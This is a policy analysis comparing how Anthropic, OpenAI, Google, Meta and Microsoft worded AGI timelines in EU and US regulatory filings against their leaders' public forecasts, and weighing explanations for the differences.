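Meta refused to sign the EU AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers" in a statement quoted in Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it has to show compliance another way. As of January 2026, Chinese developers had not signed either, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

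xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. The company thus accepted the chapter with the forecasting duty and rejected the ones about documents and copyright.

None of the three largest US developers gave a date for AGI when announcing that it would sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* calls AI "a core technology for nation building—akin to electricity" and promotes the company's plans for European data centres. It does not mention AGI, although an earlier OpenAI white paper on the draft AI Act mentioned it as part of the company's mission. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warns that parts of the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

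### Applying AI and simplifying the rules

The Commission held two broader calls for evidence in 2025. The first, in the spring, was about its Apply AI Strategy, a plan to get more European companies and public bodies to use AI. The Commission published the strategy that October. It is unclear what the large developers wrote in reply or whether any of them gave a date for AGI.

The "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe" led to a summit in Brussels on 17 November 2026. One of its authors presented an overview at a meeting of national AI officials the next day, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. European officials are therefore hearing about much more powerful AI, though not necessarily from companies' consultation responses.

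The second call concerned the digital omnibus, a package to simplify EU rules on data, cybersecurity and AI. The call ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *EU Seeks Input on Simplifying AI Act, Cookies and Cyber Rules* (2025) reports. Meta (2025) opened its submission by saying that "a sense of urgency is needed". It gave Europe's weak competitiveness as the reason and cited Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written a report on the subject for the Commission. Microsoft's requests on data rules were narrower, and it later described them as mainly about consistent enforcement of EU privacy law and an update to the rules on cookies and electronic communications.

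Compliance dates became the central issue. Draghi wanted a pause in applying the Act, but the Commission at first preferred simplification to "stopping the clock", according to IAPP's *AI Act, ePrivacy Directive included in European Commission's consultation on digital simplification*. But in November 2025, the Commission proposed later deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, says in its *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the Act's success "hinges largely" on more realistic deadlines. OpenAI (2026) also welcomed the easing of timelines.

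The companies got the delay, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new deadlines for high-risk systems fall in 2027 and 2028, and the AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments also banned AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps comes into force* (2026) reports. In July, the rest of the package, including changes to privacy law, still had to pass through the legislature, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

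The omnibus postponed the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay covers nearly all of the period that Anthropic had given the US government as the earliest for powerful AI to arrive. An official who took that forecast seriously might have wanted the rules sooner, or might have expected rules written for hiring software to matter little by then. The omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which are more relevant to powerful AI.

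### What replaced AGI in the argument

Legal certainty was the companies' most useful argument about the Code. The drafters could only explain how to comply with the Act, so a company had a strong case for removing a measure if it could show that the measure went beyond the Act. An AGI forecast would have added little, because the Act's requirements in 2025 did not depend on when AGI would arrive. Google was still making this argument about legal certainty in 2026, when it objected that many provisions in the second draft of a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, lacked "a clear legal basis" in the Act.

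The competitiveness argument includes dates, but only for economic growth. Google said AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy by 2034, or 8%. Anthropic cited an estimate of more than €1 trillion a year by the mid-2030s. That is about 6% on Google's figures, which would be a modest gain if "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" had been working since 2027. The estimate is compatible with that timeline, because "more than" sets no upper limit and Europe might adopt AI slowly. But the European announcement alone does not indicate how soon Anthropic expected powerful AI.

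### One pace, two conclusions

The companies did mention how fast AI was advancing, usually to ask for flexibility. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft warned against "locking in rapidly evolving safety and security practices". The joint paper gave "the rapid pace of industry development" as a reason for less paperwork.

In November 2026 a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament drew the opposite conclusion in an open letter. According to Uuk, they argued that the newest models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities and that systemic risk had changed sharply within the year. They wanted the Commission to enforce the Act and the Code fully and to build the capacity to check companies' claims itself. The Commission had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

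Rapid AI progress can support either side of the dispute over repeat testing. The second draft would have required companies to repeat their evaluations every six months. The companies wanted to repeat them only after a material change, because a fixed schedule could take staff away from more useful safety work. But a model can become more dangerous without changing if someone builds better tools around it, and old test results become misleading sooner when those tools improve quickly.

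Rapid progress is a good reason to let companies choose their testing methods, since today's tests will soon be obsolete, and an equally good reason to set how often they must test. Anthropic wrote that policies should be flexible because AI "moves fast and changes constantly", but it also supported mandatory safety frameworks. The final Code makes a similar compromise. It gives companies considerable freedom in how they evaluate models, but requires them to update risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

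## How the filed forecasts compare with what company leaders said in public

In January 2025 Sam Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's term. Two months later OpenAI sent the Trump administration a fifteen-page submission that gave no date for AGI. Google's submission also left out the estimate that Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, was giving in interviews. Anthropic's submission came much closer to what its chief executive was saying in public.

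### Anthropic's dates

In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, quoted by 404 Media, Dario Amodei forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". He was sure that several American companies would have the chips and money to build it, and wanted export controls to stop Chinese companies from building it too. Anthropic gave the same years when it argued for export controls in its March filing, but wrote "could emerge" instead of "most likely".

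The latest date in Anthropic's filing, however, is earlier than Amodei's. In a February statement on the AI summit in Paris, he wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Anthropic told the government that powerful AI would be built during this Administration, which ends in January 2029, almost two years before the end of 2030.

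Amodei has given different sizes for the "country". He described 10 million people to ChinaTalk, all of them "polymathic Nobel Prize winners in any field". He described 50 million in his January 2026 essay, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Compared with Amodei's public statements, Anthropic's filing softened the consequences of powerful AI more than its arrival date. Four days after Anthropic filed, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The closest equivalent in the filing was a forecast that 2025 would "likely mark the beginning of more visible, large-scale economic effects". Anthropic also asked for better labour statistics in the filing but did not mention unemployment, which Amodei was publicly warning about by May.

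### The dates OpenAI left behind

Altman's forecast to Bloomberg covers the same period as Anthropic's "during this Administration", but Altman said "probably" where Anthropic wrote "will". In a blog post that month, *Reflections*, he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* quotes the post and gives two definitions of AGI. OpenAI's own definition is about outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". The other, which OpenAI reportedly shared with Microsoft, is AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. AI could meet one definition years before the other, so even Altman's dated forecast is hard to check.

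OpenAI's filing drew on two of Altman's essays but did not repeat their timelines. It cited *The Intelligence Age*, from September 2024, to say that the world is on the doorstep of a leap in prosperity. In the same essay, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means 2,000 to 4,000 days, it would arrive between March 2030 and September 2035. In *Three Observations*, the source of two of the filing's scaling principles, he wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were "coming into view". He expected that by 2035 anyone would be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 combined.

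Someone at OpenAI carefully edited the borrowed passages. Willison (2025) reproduces Altman's sentence comparing the falling price of AI with Moore's law, the observation that chips hold ever more transistors. Altman gave the law's doubling time as 18 months and called AI's price decline "unbelievably stronger". In the filing, Lehane gave the doubling time as roughly two years, the usual figure, and called the decline "even more dramatic".

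### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Hassabis said on a podcast in January 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away. On 17 March, four days after Google filed, he told reporters it was five to ten years away, and he repeated that range on American television in April. Counting from 2025, the two ranges overlap only at 2030, so either he changed his mind within two months or the estimates were rough.

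*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published on 2 April, describes timelines as highly uncertain but calls it "plausible" that by 2030 AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper runs to about 145 pages, so it was probably well advanced when Google filed its submission. Even so, the submission mentioned only "progress toward" AGI.

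Mark Zuckerberg's forecasts were about programming. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and its rivals would probably have AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer, and in April he said he expected AI to do perhaps half of Meta's software development within a year. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said in December 2024 that AGI was plausible within about ten years. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "benchmark hacking" and proposed faster economic growth as the real test.

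Neither Axios nor PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports a timeline in its account of Microsoft's filing, and PYMNTS reports none for Meta's. PYMNTS did report Anthropic's date, including the hedge, so it would probably have noticed an equally prominent date in either of the other two filings.

| Leader or paper | Date given | Capability | The company's filing |
|---|---|---|---|
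| Amodei, January 2025 | 2026–2027, "most likely" | Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Repeats the years, softens the verb |
| Amodei, February 2025 | Almost certainly by 2030 | "Country of geniuses" | Hardens it to January 2029 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Writing 90% of code | Omits it |
| Altman, January 2025 | Probably by January 2029 | AGI | Omits it |
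| Altman, February 2025 | 2035 | Everyone's 2025 intellect available to anyone | Omits it |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | 2028–2030 | AGI | Omits it |
| Hassabis, March and April 2025 | 2030–2035 | AGI | Omits it |
| Google DeepMind, April 2025 | Plausibly by 2030 | Top 1% of skilled adults, non-physical tasks | Omits it |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | 2025 | Mid-level software engineer | None reported |
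| Suleyman, December 2024 | Within about ten years | AGI | None reported |

### Did the companies write for the White House?

One explanation is that companies told the Trump administration what it wanted to hear. Vice President Vance had said in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Casey Newton argued in Platformer that the companies had acted on that message, citing how rarely the word "safety" appears in their filings. He compared Anthropic's talk of national security to the peanut butter in which a dog owner hides a pill.

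Newton's count of one use of "safety" is right for Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), but the word appears three times in OpenAI's filing. One is in the name of the AI Safety Institute, and the other two are in a request about safety and security standards abroad. None refers to dangers from OpenAI's own models, so the correction barely weakens his argument. A bigger weakness is that a company can discuss danger without using the word. Google, for example, wanted the government to test whether models could help with biological and nuclear weapons, which is a safety measure.

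If companies tailor forecasts to the reader, their filings should include the forecasts that would please the reader and omit the rest. Anthropic's filing fits this explanation, because the company measured its date in presidential terms and closed by offering Trump a "tremendous opportunity to enable American dominance in AI". OpenAI's filing fits it poorly, because the company left out the forecast Altman gave Bloomberg, which would also have flattered Trump.

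OpenAI may instead have written the filing to support its own requests. A near date would have weakened its case for a voluntary partnership. Officials may also have heard the forecast outside the filing. In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, Lehane said the administration had been "incredibly accessible" for detailed conversations about AI strategy.

A harsher version of the charge comes from Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Brakel (2025), in *The White House AI Action Plan*, accused company lobbyists of three tactics:

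- **Distraction.** They dwell on minor matters, such as tax breaks for training data centre ventilation engineers or whether civil servants use ChatGPT.
- **Exaggeration.** They treat any government action as surrender to China.
- **Undermining the states.** They complain of "fragmented" regulation in order to get federal preemption.

Brakel wanted companies that talk on podcasts about massive risks to say something similar in Washington.

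OpenAI's filing matches all three to some degree. It does ask for tax-advantaged savings plans to cover training ventilation technicians, though in a single bullet point. Its claim that losing fair use would end the race with China is a good example of exaggeration. Google's filing matches the third. Anthropic's is a poor match because it does not request preemption and repeats much of what Amodei was saying in public. Brakel himself praised its proposals on labour statistics.

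Some of Brakel's evidence is doubtful. He said that almost all of the 8,000 respondents agreed on NIST as a possible overseer, but most respondents were individuals writing about copyright. In a talk dated two days before the government published the submissions, he also described what a search of all of them would find. He did not discuss timelines, so his criticism bears on them only indirectly. None of the companies appears to have answered Newton or Brakel in public.

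### Did they just answer the question?

A more mundane explanation is that a filing is an institution's response to a specific request. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) sought "priority actions that should be included in the Plan" rather than forecasts. Interviewers, by contrast, ask leaders for their personal estimates and get them. If this explanation is right, companies would leave dates out of their filings unless a request required them.

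That description fits Google and OpenAI well. Google DeepMind's paper also supports it, because the paper shows that Google was willing to publish a date under its own name when the subject was AGI. Anthropic fits if we take the rule about requests seriously, because its requests depended most on powerful AI arriving soon and it was the company that supplied a date.

Legal caution is a less convincing part of the explanation. OpenAI had a reason to be cautious, since reaching AGI would reportedly end Microsoft's access to its technology. But if companies were hedging because the filings were formal documents, their web announcements should be firmer. Anthropic's was, but OpenAI's was vaguer than its filing. Caution also doesn't explain why Anthropic wrote "will be built", the least hedged wording in any of these forecasts.

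The explanations probably overlap in practice, but the brief explains why a date is included or left out in more of the filings than the others do. The intended reader has more influence on how a company words the date.

### Are short timelines promotional?

Sceptics have a simpler answer, that a near date for AGI attracts investors, staff and attention. Hassabis has some sympathy with this view, and agreed on the same January podcast that a company's declaration in 2025 that it had reached AGI would probably be marketing.

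The filings give mixed support to the view that short timelines are always promotional, which would lead us to expect them in the filings too. Anthropic's filing does contain one, and the company had announced a $3.5 billion funding round three days earlier. OpenAI's filing gives no date, although the company was then raising up to $40 billion in a deal it announced on 31 March. Investors may not read government dockets, which is a fair objection, but it limits the promotional explanation to particular audiences and makes much of it a form of the tailoring explanation.

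Promotional forecasts should also keep receding, because a date that is always two years away never arrives. Amodei's forecast moved back by about seven months in a year. The midpoint of his earlier range, "2026-2027", is 1 January 2027. In his January 2026 essay, he thought AI "more capable than everyone" might come in one to two years, and the midpoint of that range is late July 2027. An unrevised forecast would not have moved, while one that always stayed the same distance away would have moved by twelve months. Some of the shift might be because being more capable than everyone is a higher bar than being smarter than almost all humans.

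The White House made a similar accusation in October 2025, when David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Amodei replied with a statement listing the policies on which Anthropic and the administration agreed, including much of the AI Action Plan. His reply addressed the suggestion that Anthropic was hostile to the administration better than the one about its motive, which no outsider can determine from the texts.

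### The newest dates and the current policy papers

The gap between OpenAI's filings and its public statements was clearest in October 2025. On the 27th, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House about electricity and regulation, giving dates for its data centres but none for AGI. On the 28th, Altman announced internal goals of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. These were goals rather than forecasts, and he warned that OpenAI might miss them, but officials could not have learned from the letter that the company was planning around such dates. In February 2026, Altman went further, telling a summit in New Delhi that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

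In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that if the exponential trend continues, which he called "not certain", AI "cannot possibly be more than a few years" from beating humans at essentially everything. He also forecast that AI will "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. Fortune reported him as saying at Davos that it would "eliminate half of all white-collar jobs within five years". Unless he spoke much more strongly at Davos than he wrote that month, Fortune dropped the word "entry-level" and made his forecast sound much more certain.

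Hassabis, also at Davos, gave AGI about a 50% chance by the end of the decade. His statement is the easiest of these to use because it includes a probability. Microsoft's AI chief has apparently become much bolder. According to a Fortune headline that ran beside Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, he predicts that AI will automate all white-collar work within 18 months.

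The companies' policy papers, by contrast, have become less specific. In its 2025 filing to the government, Anthropic named a specific year. On its current policy page, *Policy*, the company expects systems "smarter than Nobel Prize winners in many fields" to arrive "in the next few years". As of 2026, "the next few years" could mean 2029 or later, and "many fields" may be fewer than the "most disciplines" in the filing. The page links to a paper with 2028 in its title, but that paper is about competition between the United States and China.

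Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June, drops the company's single earlier reference to AGI and gives no date for anything like it. It compares AI's effect on jobs with that of electrification and computers, and urges the government to rely on data, "not guesswork". Google does discuss AGI elsewhere on its policy site, where it defines the term as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and describes its benefits.

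Since March 2025, public and official wording has moved further apart on AGI dates but closer together on what governments should do. Anthropic used to ask officials to encourage companies to share information about testing, and now wants the law to require them to publish evaluations of catastrophic risk. It also names loss of control of AI systems as a danger. Google wanted voluntary evaluations in 2025. It now proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight, modelled on private bodies that write and enforce binding rules for their members. Developers would have to join once they had built a frontier model, identified at first by 10^26 training calculations and later by dangerous capabilities. This requirement does not depend on when AGI arrives, so Google does not have to give the government a date.
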